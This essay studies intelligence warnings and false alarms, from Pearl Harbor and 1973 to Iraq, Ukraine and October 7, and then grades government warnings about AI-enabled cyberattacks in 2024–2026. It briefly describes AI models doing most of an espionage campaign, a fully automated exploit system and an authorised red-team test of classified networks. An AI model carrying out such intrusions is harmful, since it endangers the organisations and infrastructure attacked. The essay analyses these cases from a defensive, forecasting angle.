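Early studies of surprise attacks blamed a shortage of information, according to INSS (2025), an Israeli security institute. Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor changed the debate. It separates signals, the information that points to the real danger, from noise, the mass of information that points elsewhere or nowhere. American officials had signals that Japan might strike Pearl Harbor, but other reports suggested Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier indications of an attack had also lowered America's guard, according to History News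 Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. The reports that mattered became obvious only after the attack, so an inquiry that works backwards will find a much clearer trail than anyone could see beforehand.

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the American political scientist Betts (1978) argues that no reorganisation can eliminate intelligence failures, because the evidence is usually ambiguous, leaders often dismiss correct estimates, and reforms decay over time. He also finds drawbacks in the popular remedies. Analysts who always report the worst case will raise so many false alarms that leaders stop listening. An official assigned to argue the opposite case is easy to ignore, because everyone knows the official is only doing a job.

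A footnote in the article repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who denied every prediction of war from 1903 to 1950 and reportedly said, "I was only wrong twice." Two wrong years out of 47 is a 96% success rate, but those years were presumably 1914 and 1939, when the world wars began.

The historian Azar Gat's *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024) goes further than Betts and finds that surprise succeeded every time an attacker attempted it in the 20th century. That overstates the point, because an attacker who loses the advantage of surprise may call off the attack, and nobody then counts the case. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim, who noted this form of the prevention paradox in 1976.

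### Israel's false alarm in May 1973

Israel's army in 1973 consisted mostly of reservists, and its plans assumed at least two days' warning to call them up. Military intelligence had promised five or six. Its analysts assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called these assumptions "the concept."

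In April 1973 Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser and an Israeli spy, warned that war would begin in mid-May. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, military intelligence rated the probability of an attack "very low", but the army called up some reserves and moved a few units forward. No war came, but much of the Egyptian artillery and bridging equipment stayed near the Suez Canal.

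By early October the evidence was much stronger. King Hussein of Jordan had flown secretly to Israel on September 25 to tell the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syria's army had taken up attack positions. Aerial photographs showed 850 Syrian tanks near the Golan Heights, up from 250 in May, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from 2. At a meeting on October 3, Aryeh Shalev, the head of research in military intelligence, reminded Meir that his branch had been right in May, and he again rated the risk as low. Meir thanked him for calming her down. Egypt and Syria attacked three days later, and 2,656 Israelis died in the war.

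The false alarm seems to have changed which advisers the leaders believed. According to a note in Betts' article, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility after being wrong in May and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. In October, when he was right, he could not persuade his colleagues.

A small loss of credibility was reasonable. Suppose a minister trusts two advisers equally, and one puts the chance of war at 5% and the other at 50%. If no war comes, by Bayes' rule the minister should put about 66% of their trust in the first adviser and 34% in the second. If the advisers repeat their estimates in the next crisis, the minister's own estimate should be about 20%, down from 28%. For a country that could lose thousands of soldiers in a surprise attack, a 20% chance of war would still justify calling up the reserves. The evidence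 had also changed by October, when Syria had more than three times as many tanks at the front as before.

Historians disagree about what had happened in May:

| Reading of May 1973 | What the warning was | What Israel's leaders should have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt never intended to attack that month | A false alarm | To trust military intelligence slightly more |
| Egypt and Syria meant to attack, but Israel's measures or diplomacy stopped them | An averted event | That mobilising or negotiating works |
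| Israel's leaders never thought that war was imminent | Hardly a warning at all | Very little about false alarms |

Many people came to believe that Israel had deterred an attack. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) says that negotiations had "seemingly" averted one, and that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had "cried wolf" many times in the previous two years. On that account, Egypt's empty threats dulled the response as much as any Israeli warning did.

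*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) rejects the deterrence explanation. It argues that minutes of government and general staff meetings show Israel's leaders did not expect war in May and called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. They were worried about the arrival of Libyan and Iraqi aircraft in Egypt, because it met the concept's condition for war. The government told the army to prepare for a war at the end of the summer, then ignored its own directive when the time came.

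The minutes are better evidence than memoirs of what leaders thought in May. But Shalev still used May as an argument on October 3, so remembering the episode as a false alarm could influence the decision even if it had not been one.

Other causes may have mattered more. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Missing Signal*, the historian Uri Bar-Joseph argues that leaders relied on secret listening devices near Cairo, which they expected to reveal any preparations for war. Oren (2022), in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, argues that Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, thought mobilising would do more harm than waiting, especially three weeks before an election, and were confident that the army could repel an invasion. Although Dayan still thought war unlikely after Hussein's visit, he sent part of an armoured brigade to the Golan Heights, which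 Brookings credits with saving the Israeli position there.

After the 1973 war, the official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and the Foreign Ministry build up their own research staffs to challenge military intelligence. Military intelligence also set up a devil's advocate department. These reforms addressed the mistake of believing one overconfident adviser, but Israel suffered another major intelligence failure in Lebanon within a decade. In 2013 Amos Yadlin, a former head of military intelligence, complained that the trauma of 1973 had made analysts hesitant and kept them focused on warning of war at the expense of other work.

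Handel (1977), in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, recommends that a vulnerable state mobilise whenever it is in doubt, even at high cost. He adds that it must avoid relaxing after frequent mobilisations and develop detailed criteria for telling real alarms from false ones. This is good advice if the criteria exist, but without them, mobilising at every doubt would have given Israel many more false alarms like the one in May 1973.

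### Iraq's missing weapons

American and British intelligence on Iraq swung the other way. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's secret nuclear programme was much further advanced than either country's agencies had believed. The attacks of September 11, 2001 came ten years later. Davis (2003), a CIA veteran, concludes from the public record that intelligence officers had warned of a major al-Qaeda attack and policy officials had received and believed the warning, but the government did not take measures to match it.

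Many officials concluded that they had waited for too much evidence. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. By the cost-loss calculation, a 1% threshold is right when the loss is a hundred times the cost of the precaution. A 1% threshold can justify searching ships or questioning scientists, but it is far too low for an invasion.

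In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, and searchers found no stockpiles. According to the Arms Control Association, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons.

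The Silberman-Robb Commission traced the claims about biological weapons mainly to one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later proved to be a fabricator. The Defense Intelligence Agency had not tried to verify his reports, and analysts discounted early signs that he was unreliable. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reported that he had not been in Iraq at some of the times when he claimed to have worked on weapons there.

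Many reports from one source can look like evidence from many sources. The debriefings of a single informant, Curveball, produced almost a hundred reports. Suppose a report from a doubtful informant is twice as likely if the weapons exist as if they don't. One such report should raise an analyst's estimate of the probability that they exist from 50% to 67%. Ten reports from ten independent informants would raise it to 99.9%, but ten from the same informant should leave it near 67%.

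The commission's other main criticism was that analysts had not made clear how much of their judgment rested on assumptions about Iraq and how little on evidence. The commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence, but the president had not authorised it to examine how politicians used the intelligence they received.

In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler examined the government's public use of intelligence. It faulted an over-reliance on human sources whom the Secret Intelligence Service had not properly checked, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004). It also found that a government dossier of September 2002 had left out warnings about the limits of the intelligence, an omission Butler called "a serious weakness" (RFE/RL, 2004). He said the dossier should not have included the claim that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons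 within 45 minutes. According to the Acronym Institute's summary, Butler concluded that the government had pushed the intelligence to its "outer limits" but had not deliberately distorted it.

The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler report, gives the clearest official support for the idea that agencies overcorrect. The committee detected a tendency in British assessments to overreact to previous errors, because agencies that had underestimated Saddam Hussein in 1991 did not want to do so again. This risked turning worst-case estimates into the accepted view.

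Some of the later reforms improved warnings without simply raising the standard of evidence. *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, part of the later Chilcot inquiry's report, quotes testimony that since the Butler review every British assessment has carried a box on its front page describing the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence behind it. The box lets analysts report a danger early without sounding certain. Other incentives still discouraged admitting mistakes. The Los Angeles Times reported that CIA analysts lost their jobs after arguing, once the war was over, that the agency should admit Curveball had duped it.

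Iraq also affected how people judged later intelligence. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible. Parliament still voted 285 to 272 against supporting military action. Prime Minister David Cameron told MPs that the Iraq episode had poisoned the well of public opinion. Many MPs had other reasons for voting no, including doubt that air strikes would help, so the vote doesn't show how many disbelieved the intelligence.

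### The warning about Ukraine

In the autumn of 2021, American and British agencies concluded that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. They briefed their allies in private and then, from December, published far more of what they knew than governments normally do:

| Date | What officials disclosed or predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 3, 2021 | Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, as early as the new year | Russia invaded on February 24 with a force of roughly that size |
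| January 14, 2022 | Russian agents were in place to stage an attack in eastern Ukraine as a pretext | Staged or disputed incidents in February, but hard to tie to this plot |
| January 22 | Moscow was considering a named politician to lead a puppet government in Kyiv (a British disclosure) | He denied it, and Russia never took Kyiv |
| February 3 | Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian atrocity | No such film appeared |
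| February 11 | An attack could come at any time, and allies heard February 16 as a possible date | The date passed quietly |
| February 18 | President Joe Biden was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade within days | Invasion six days later |

Iraq came up repeatedly. When a State Department spokesman announced the alleged plan for a fake film, Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for evidence and said he remembered the claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, answered a similar question by saying officials had used intelligence in 2003 to start a war and were now using it to prevent one. This distinction between motives was reasonable, but it gave listeners no way to judge whether the intelligence was correct.

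The French and German governments knew about the Russian troops but doubted that Putin would launch a full invasion of Ukraine, because they thought Russia would lose too much by it. Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the Americans had been right, and that his own services had expected the "monstrous" cost of conquering Ukraine to make Russia choose another option. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. The memory of Iraq made it easier to doubt the Americans, but the main disagreement was about what Putin would consider rational. Israeli analysts had made a similar error in 1973, when they assumed that Arab governments would not start a war they expected to lose.

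In January 2022, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, asked Western leaders to stop spreading panic. He later said that if he had told Ukrainians everything the Americans told him, the economy would have lost $7 billion a month.

When February 16 passed without an invasion, a Russian spokeswoman mocked Western media by asking for a schedule of the year's invasions so she could plan her holiday. The date was the most precise part of the warning, and for eight days it looked like a false alarm. Nobody outside Moscow knows for certain whether the date was wrong or Putin postponed the attack. On February 17, Secretary of State Antony Blinken acknowledged at the United Nations that earlier intelligence had not always proved correct. He then listed the steps he expected Russia to take, including a manufactured pretext, missile strikes and an advance on Kyiv, and all three came within days.

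### Whether the disclosures restored credibility

Many officials say that the disclosures repaired some of the damage from Iraq. In theory, a specific prediction that comes true should do this better than a vague one. Suppose that after Iraq, someone is only 15% confident that the agencies are good. A vague warning that "tensions may rise" might come true 90% of the time if the agencies are good and 60% if they are poor, so if it does, confidence should rise only to 21%. A warning of a full invasion within weeks might come true 50% of the time if the agencies are good and 5% if they are poor. If it comes true, confidence should rise to 64%, and if it fails, confidence should fall to about 9%.

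Allied governments behaved roughly as this calculation suggests. Within weeks of the invasion, the head of French military intelligence lost his job. German intelligence moved from doubt to frequent warnings, and in 2024 Kahl said that Russia could be capable of attacking NATO by the end of the decade. He may be right, and there was far more evidence of Russian aggression by then. But an agency that was overcorrecting would also give this kind of warning, and nobody can check it before the end of the decade.

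The evidence about the public is thinner. In late January 2022, a poll by the European Council on Foreign Relations found that about half of French and German respondents, and nearly three quarters of Poles, expected Russia to invade Ukraine that year. The French and German publics were therefore less sceptical than the experts. But Russian tanks were all over the news, so the poll can't show how much the American disclosures contributed to these expectations. A later rise in trust would be equally hard to interpret, because the invasion changed opinions about Russia and its accusers.

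Credibility earned on one question doesn't transfer automatically to another. Outsiders could see the Russian build-up in 2022 in pictures published by satellite companies, while the weapons in Iraq were supposedly hidden. The same American agencies that predicted the invasion of Ukraine expected Kyiv to fall within days. Six months earlier they had made the opposite error in Afghanistan, overestimating how long the government's army would fight.

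Correctly predicting the invasion of Ukraine did not make American warnings credible to people who suspected American motives. On March 7, 2024, the American embassy in Moscow warned that extremists had imminent plans to attack large gatherings in the city, including concerts, and told Americans to avoid crowds for 48 hours. No such attack came in that time. On March 19 Putin called the Western warnings blackmail intended to frighten Russians. Three days later gunmen from the Islamic State group killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow. The embassy had been specific about the kind of target but wrong about the time, an error also made in the warning about February 16, and hostility to the United States made the error easier to exploit.

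The evidence therefore suggests only that a specific disclosure that comes true raises the warner's credibility about similar dangers among allies who were doubtful but open to persuasion. Disclosures are also subject to the prevention paradox, in which a warning that averts a danger looks like a false alarm. The claim about the atrocity film still looks false to sceptics because no film appeared.

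### The attack of October 7, 2023

In the weeks before Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, Israelis were marking the 50th anniversary of the 1973 war, and the media were discussing whether a similar intelligence failure could happen again, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024). In the attack, Hamas gunmen broke through the fence around Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

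The Israeli army published its inquiries in February 2025, and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, published a summary a week later. Both agencies had known of versions of Hamas's attack plan, which Israelis called Jericho Wall, since 2018. Their analysts treated it as an aspiration beyond Hamas's ability. They believed Hamas wanted quiet and economic benefits, and gave more attention to Iran and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Like the concept of 1973, this belief gave analysts an innocent explanation for almost any preparation they saw. When an analyst warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, a senior officer dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

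In the hours before Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023, Israeli officials noticed that its fighters had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards. Fighters had done this before without attacking. Commanders discussed the signs by telephone before dawn, concluded that an exercise was the most likely explanation, and left most of the border force as it was, partly because a visible response might have revealed their sources to Hamas. In 1973, Israeli military intelligence had also held back its most sensitive listening devices until a few days before the war, partly to avoid exposing them.

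The earlier SIM activations were not official warnings, so they do not fit the definition of a false alarm. But they had a similar effect inside the intelligence services, because analysts learned from them that the signal was usually harmless. That was correct on average, but the burden of sending more troops to the fence for one night was small compared with the possible loss, so even a small chance of an attack justified it.

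An obvious weakness of the army's inquiries is that officers were judging their own institution. In November 2025 a panel of retired officers under Sami Turgeman reviewed the inquiries and found several inadequate. The inquiries also did not examine the decisions of elected leaders. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that these leaders' worldviews and priorities explain whether they challenge, discount or ignore warnings, and that explanations based only on psychology and organisation miss this. Successive Israeli governments had chosen to contain Hamas and allow Qatari money into Gaza. A warning that Hamas was preparing for war would have contradicted that policy.

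### Failing to warn and failing to heed

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said nobody had warned him of an attack from Gaza. The army disclosed that military intelligence had sent him four letters in the spring and summer of 2023, warning that Israel's enemies saw its internal political conflict as a weakness. His office replied that the letters had not predicted a Hamas attack and had described the group as deterred. Both accounts can be true, because the general warning reached the prime minister while the detailed evidence about Gaza stayed with analysts and officers who did not believe it.

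Davis' steps for judging September 11 (was a warning given, received, believed and acted on?) help to locate the break in each case:

| Case | Did leaders receive a warning? | Did they believe it? | Did they act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | Yes, in general terms | Yes | Too little |
| Israel, October 1973 | From King Hussein, yes, but their own analysts reassured them | No | Small reinforcements only |
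| Iraq, 2002 | Yes, a false one | Yes | They invaded |
| France and Germany, early 2022 | Yes, a detailed one | Mostly not | Diplomacy, few preparations |
| Israel, October 2023 | Only in general terms | Unclear | No change at the Gaza border |

Whether a case is classified as a failure to warn can change as archives open. The Agranat Commission blamed generals but not politicians, and the public did not learn about Hussein's visit for many years. It also emerged that on October 5, 1973, five of the six senior analysts covering Egypt and Syria in Israeli military intelligence thought war was certain or highly likely, but Israel's leaders did not know this. That part of the failure was a failure to warn, and an agency can reduce such failures by letting leaders see its analysts' disagreements.

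Reforms inside an agency do little when leaders hear a warning but won't act. Demanding more certainty doesn't help either. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) argues that planners who expect an unmistakable warning before an attack have a false sense of security. In January 2003 Davis proposed that policy officials take part in every stage of producing a warning, so that they would recognise their own thinking in it and be readier to pay for precautions. He based this loosely on Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, where policy and intelligence officials sit together, though he admitted his view of it might be romanticised.

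Eighteen months later the Butler inquiry found that the same committee's assessments were the main basis for the Iraq dossier, and it recommended that future heads of the committee be "demonstrably beyond influence". Butler wanted analysts to be more independent of policymakers because leaders had acted on a false warning, whereas Davis had wanted the two groups to work more closely because leaders had failed to act on a true one.

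## What governments have warned about AI and what followed

British and American intelligence agencies, which warned about Iraq and Ukraine, now warn about artificial intelligence too. Their public warnings about AI go back only to about 2024, and most are about hacking.

The table lists the main official warnings and a verdict on each. A warning counts as a "hit" only if it named something outsiders could recognise and that thing then happened in time. If the wording would fit almost any outcome, or the evidence is secret, the verdict is "unverified", even if the warning was probably right. Two entries are forecasts that something was unlikely, so they can only end as an "all clear" or a "miss".

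| Date | Who | Claim | When to check | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Attackers' growing use of AI for phishing and coding will "almost certainly" continue | End of 2025 | Published cases rose from 5 in 2023 to 80 in 2025 | Hit |
| January 2024 | NCSC | AI will "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks | January 2026 | Serious incidents rose, but AI's part in that is unknown | Unverified |
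| January 2024 | NCSC | More advanced uses of AI are "unlikely" before 2025 | End of 2024 | No published case that year | All clear |
| During 2024 | US agencies | AI fakes could help hostile groups disrupt the election | November 2024 | Fakes circulated without disrupting it | False alarm |
| May 2025 | NCSC | AI will "almost certainly" make attacks more frequent and intense | End of 2027 | Attacks using AI are rising | Not yet due |
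| May 2025 | NCSC | Fully automated advanced attacks are "unlikely" to 2027 | End of 2027 | Google reported an automated attack in November 2026 | Probable miss |
| June 11, 2026 | Senator Mark Warner | An AI model broke into almost all classified US systems in hours | At once, with access to the evidence | An official gave a milder account of an authorised test | Unverified |
| June 22, 2026 | Five Eyes cyber agencies | AI will transform attack and defence within "months" | No date | More attacks by AI agents, no national crisis | Unverified |
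| September 8, 2026 | Three US security agencies | Six Chinese companies are copying American models on an "industrial" scale | At once, with access to the evidence | The dispute continues | Unverified |
| November 3, 2026 | NCSC chief | "Real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months | Spring 2027 | A "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks | Not yet due |
| November 2026 | NCSC | AI-powered attacks on UK critical infrastructure within two years | November 2028 | Two such attacks succeeded in Switzerland | Not yet due |

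Nine of the eleven entries are warnings. One is a hit, one is a false alarm and seven are undecided, so the false alarm ratio could end up between 11% and 89%. The December 2026 warnings about weaknesses in internet cryptography are too recent to grade, and the evidence for them is secret.

### The British forecasts of 2024 and 2025

The NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, attaches a standard probability phrase to most of its judgements, which makes its forecasts easier to grade than most. Its *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years.

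The NCSC's safest forecast was that attackers would keep increasing their use of AI. The best public count is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that collects published reports of attacks that used AI. It lists 5 attacks in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 80 in 2025. The compilers grade about half of all their cases as confirmed, and they caution that the counts include only attacks that people noticed and reported. Still, extra attention alone is unlikely to explain a sixteenfold rise. The NCSC deserves little credit for the forecast because almost anyone could have made it.

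The NCSC's headline forecast, that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks, had a deadline but no baseline and no estimate of how large the increase would be. Its annual reviews record 430 incidents handled in the year to August 2024 and 429 in the following year, while the number it rated nationally significant rose from 89 to 204. On this measure volume was flat and impact rose sharply, but the figures don't show how much AI affected either. In late 2024 the annual review, NCSC (2024), stated that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. This repeats the forecast almost word for word, and the NCSC's own statement is weak evidence that its forecast came true.

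One NCSC judgement cannot be graded because the agency made it in two incompatible ways. In a paragraph on malware, it judged that AI would "highly likely" help only attackers who were already capable. In a table in the same document, it gave novices a "moderate uplift" in the same area. In early 2025 *AI Hacking Incidents* recorded a novice building malware with AI and a ransomware kit that needed no coding, so whether the NCSC was right depends on which passage a reader uses.

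The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, made a riskier forecast. It judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" to 2027, which in official British usage means a chance of roughly a quarter to a third. It also said, without giving a probability, that skilled people would need to remain involved. Six months later Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its Claude model to do 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign. The campaign was still consistent with the forecast, because people reportedly stepped in for a few key decisions.

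Then, on November 16, Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google had described an attack with no human involved at any stage. The system compares the code of widely used software before and after the maker publishes a fix, works out what flaw was fixed, then writes and launches an attack on that flaw. The hackers seem to have aimed it at French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not link them to a named group or state.

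Whether this attack was "advanced" is debatable. The system exploited flaws that the software makers had already fixed, and it left noisy traces, which a skilled spy would avoid. The NCSC could reasonably reply that it had meant something more sophisticated. Whether the attack was the "first", as Google said, also depends on definitions, since *AI Hacking Incidents* had already listed 25 attacks that AI ran on its own. But the NCSC's flat statement that skilled people would need to remain in the loop now looks wrong, and more than a year of the forecast period is left, so "probable miss" seems fair.

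One wrong forecast does not show that the NCSC estimated the probability badly. The agency has since published another assessment, with projections to 2028. Agencies should update their forecasts, but when a new forecast replaces an old one before its deadline, few people go back to check the old one's accuracy.

### Fakes in the 2024 election

American officials made fairly cautious predictions about AI and the 2024 election. In January the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, judged that generative AI would probably not create new risks but might amplify existing ones. In February the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said AI was making it easier for foreign adversaries to spread false material. According to a DHS analysis that ABC News obtained in May, AI tools probably gave foreign and domestic groups better opportunities to interfere, including by disrupting the election process. By September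 intelligence officials said AI was accelerating foreign influence campaigns but was not yet a revolutionary tool.

A phone call imitating President Biden's voice had already caused alarm in January. It went to thousands of voters two days before the New Hampshire primary and told them to save their vote for November. Biden won the primary easily. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, said he had wanted to show how dangerous AI was.

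After the election, researchers found little sign of the feared disruption. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the result, though it noted that the data were limited. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 AI fakes from elections around the world in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). Half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta, which had an interest in reporting a low figure, said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related misinformation its fact-checkers rated.

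The event that officials warned about did not happen, so the warning was a false alarm. But it was not a mistake, since officials had mostly said "may" and had asked for modest precautions. Precautions might also have averted some of the harm. Within three weeks of the New Hampshire calls, federal regulators ruled that AI-generated voices in robocalls were illegal, and OpenAI said that in the month before the vote ChatGPT refused about 250,000 requests for images of the candidates. However, people could have used other image generators, and Kapoor and Narayanan's findings suggest that a shortage of convincing fakes was never what limited misinformation. Precautions therefore probably explain only a little of why the harm did not occur.

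Two years later, the kind of content officials had worried about appeared in large amounts. Nieman Lab, citing Poynter, reported that sponsors spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Uses ranged from replacing stock footage to fabricating a monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. According to *Fortune*, the Wesleyan Media Project had by October 11 found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose that.

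Officials had mostly warned about foreign adversaries, while about 90% of the 2026 ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Spending on an ad also doesn't show that it deceived anyone or changed a vote. The later ads don't make the 2024 warning correct, because its deadline had passed, but they are a reason not to dismiss the danger based on one quiet election.

### Senator Warner and the classified systems

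On June 11, 2026, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a Banking Committee hearing that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. The tool was Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company had tightly limited access to it. Warner attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* (2026) traces the claim to a private briefing.

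The next day the government ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its models. *The Economist* quoted Warner on June 14, and few people noticed. About a week later the quotation spread on social media, where, according to Tom's Hardware, it became a claim that Anthropic's model had "hacked the NSA". On June 21 Shashank Joshi, *The Economist*'s defence editor, explained that he had quoted Warner accurately but the posts had dropped the context. The supposed hack was a red-team exercise, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission.

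Later that month an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a milder account, which SecurityWeek published as *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the test together. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had exploited them in that time. Finding a vulnerability is quicker than exploiting it, and "broke into" suggests the model had done both.

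The official's version is more plausible than Warner's, because it includes details and explains how a misunderstanding could have arisen. But it is unproven, since the official was anonymous and the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Rudd may have described successful intrusions in the briefing, or Warner may have condensed what he heard. Outsiders can't say how many systems Mythos got into.

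Every story about the incident is based on one test, and the most alarming claim comes from one private briefing. A reader who saw that claim in twenty places had seen only one piece of evidence, just as analysts with the hundred reports from Curveball had only one source.

The corrections also caused some distortion, because headlines about "debunked" claims could leave readers thinking that nothing had happened. A model that finds flaws in highly sensitive networks within hours is still a serious matter. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives who wrote to the administration about its order called the Mythos models "quite good" at such work but "not uniquely good". If they are right, other models could find similar flaws, and Warner's underlying concern applies to more than one company.

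### "Not years, it is months"

On June 22, the day after Joshi's clarification, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected the most advanced AI models to exceed industry expectations and fundamentally transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote.

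News coverage of the statement led many readers to think the Five Eyes alliance had written that devastating attacks were months away, which it had not. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) stayed close to the text. Regan's CNN report, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, went further, as did Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* repeated the *Guardian*'s version, which was the most dramatic.

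| Version | What was said to be coming | Could it fail? |
|---|---|---|
| The agencies | AI that transforms cyber attack and defence, in "months" | Hardly, since "transform" has no agreed test |
| Reuters | AI that will supercharge hacking | Only if hackers gained nothing from AI |
| CNN | Models that could overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses | Yes, in principle |
| Axios | AI capable of crippling governments and businesses | Yes, in principle |
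| The *Guardian*, through The Decoder | Models capable of taking down governments and businesses | Yes, in principle |

The last three versions are easier to test than the original, and no events so far have confirmed them. If no government falls to a cyber attack, many people will remember a false alarm and blame the agencies for a prediction that journalists wrote.

The agencies share some of the responsibility, because they wrote a short sentence that is easy to quote and misread. They wrote "The timeline is not years, it is months" without specifying what the timeline was for. It could describe when new models will appear, when attackers will be able to use them, or when the damage will begin. Later in the statement, the agencies used the same contrast to make a weaker point, that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months.

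Their advice was much more modest than the coverage. They told organisations to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, limit who has access, and rehearse for incidents, and they noted that none of this was new. These precautions cost little compared with a serious breach, so they would be worth taking even if the worst outcome were unlikely.

### The attacks that followed

AI-assisted attacks became more common in the five months after the statement. AI did some of the attack work itself in 79 of the 177 attacks that *AI Hacking Incidents* listed for 2026 up to November 17, compared with 13 of 80 in 2025 and none of 27 in 2024. Google counted 22 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them) in August, twice the monthly figure from earlier in the year. That count doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI to find the flaws.

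By late November governments were reporting cases of their own. On November 24 the Swiss NCSC's *Hot topics* (2026) announced the country's first confirmed attacks using AI agents and said all had succeeded. Two days later the agency's director revised the count to four successes in five, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the targets ran critical infrastructure, and attackers got into two of them without causing major disruption.

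The same article describes an Italian bulletin on agents that broke into many systems within a few hours. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) covers a warning from India's cyber agency about AI-assisted attacks that triggered unauthorised payments. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attacker planted malicious scripts on three servers within 13 minutes. Microsoft linked the intrusion to an AI attack tool.

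In Britain, the NCSC's statements changed quickly. Early in November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, noted that software makers were fixing far more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, well before Horne spoke. Reports of those attacks may have taken time to reach the agency. The two statements also cover different things, since AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total stays level if attackers switch tools.

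Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, also quotes the agency's judgement that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new and that the AI agents' tools gave attackers no new capability. The speed, scale and cost of attacks had changed. This supports the Reuters version of the June warning, not the *Guardian*'s. It also makes "fundamentally transforming" seem overstated, although attacking many more targets at greater speed can change the problem even without new techniques.

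A prediction that AI agents would break into organisations in several countries by the end of 2026 would have been impressively accurate. The agencies probably foresaw something like this, but the sentence they published would have seemed equally right if attacks had doubled or if only the models had improved, so it has to be rated "unverified". Warnings may also raise the count of AI incidents, because companies that have just heard about AI attacks look harder for signs of AI when they investigate an attack.

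### Outages that were not a hit

From November 11 to 17, 2026, a run of technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The failures came a week after Horne's warning, and to many people they looked like the predicted wave of AI attacks.

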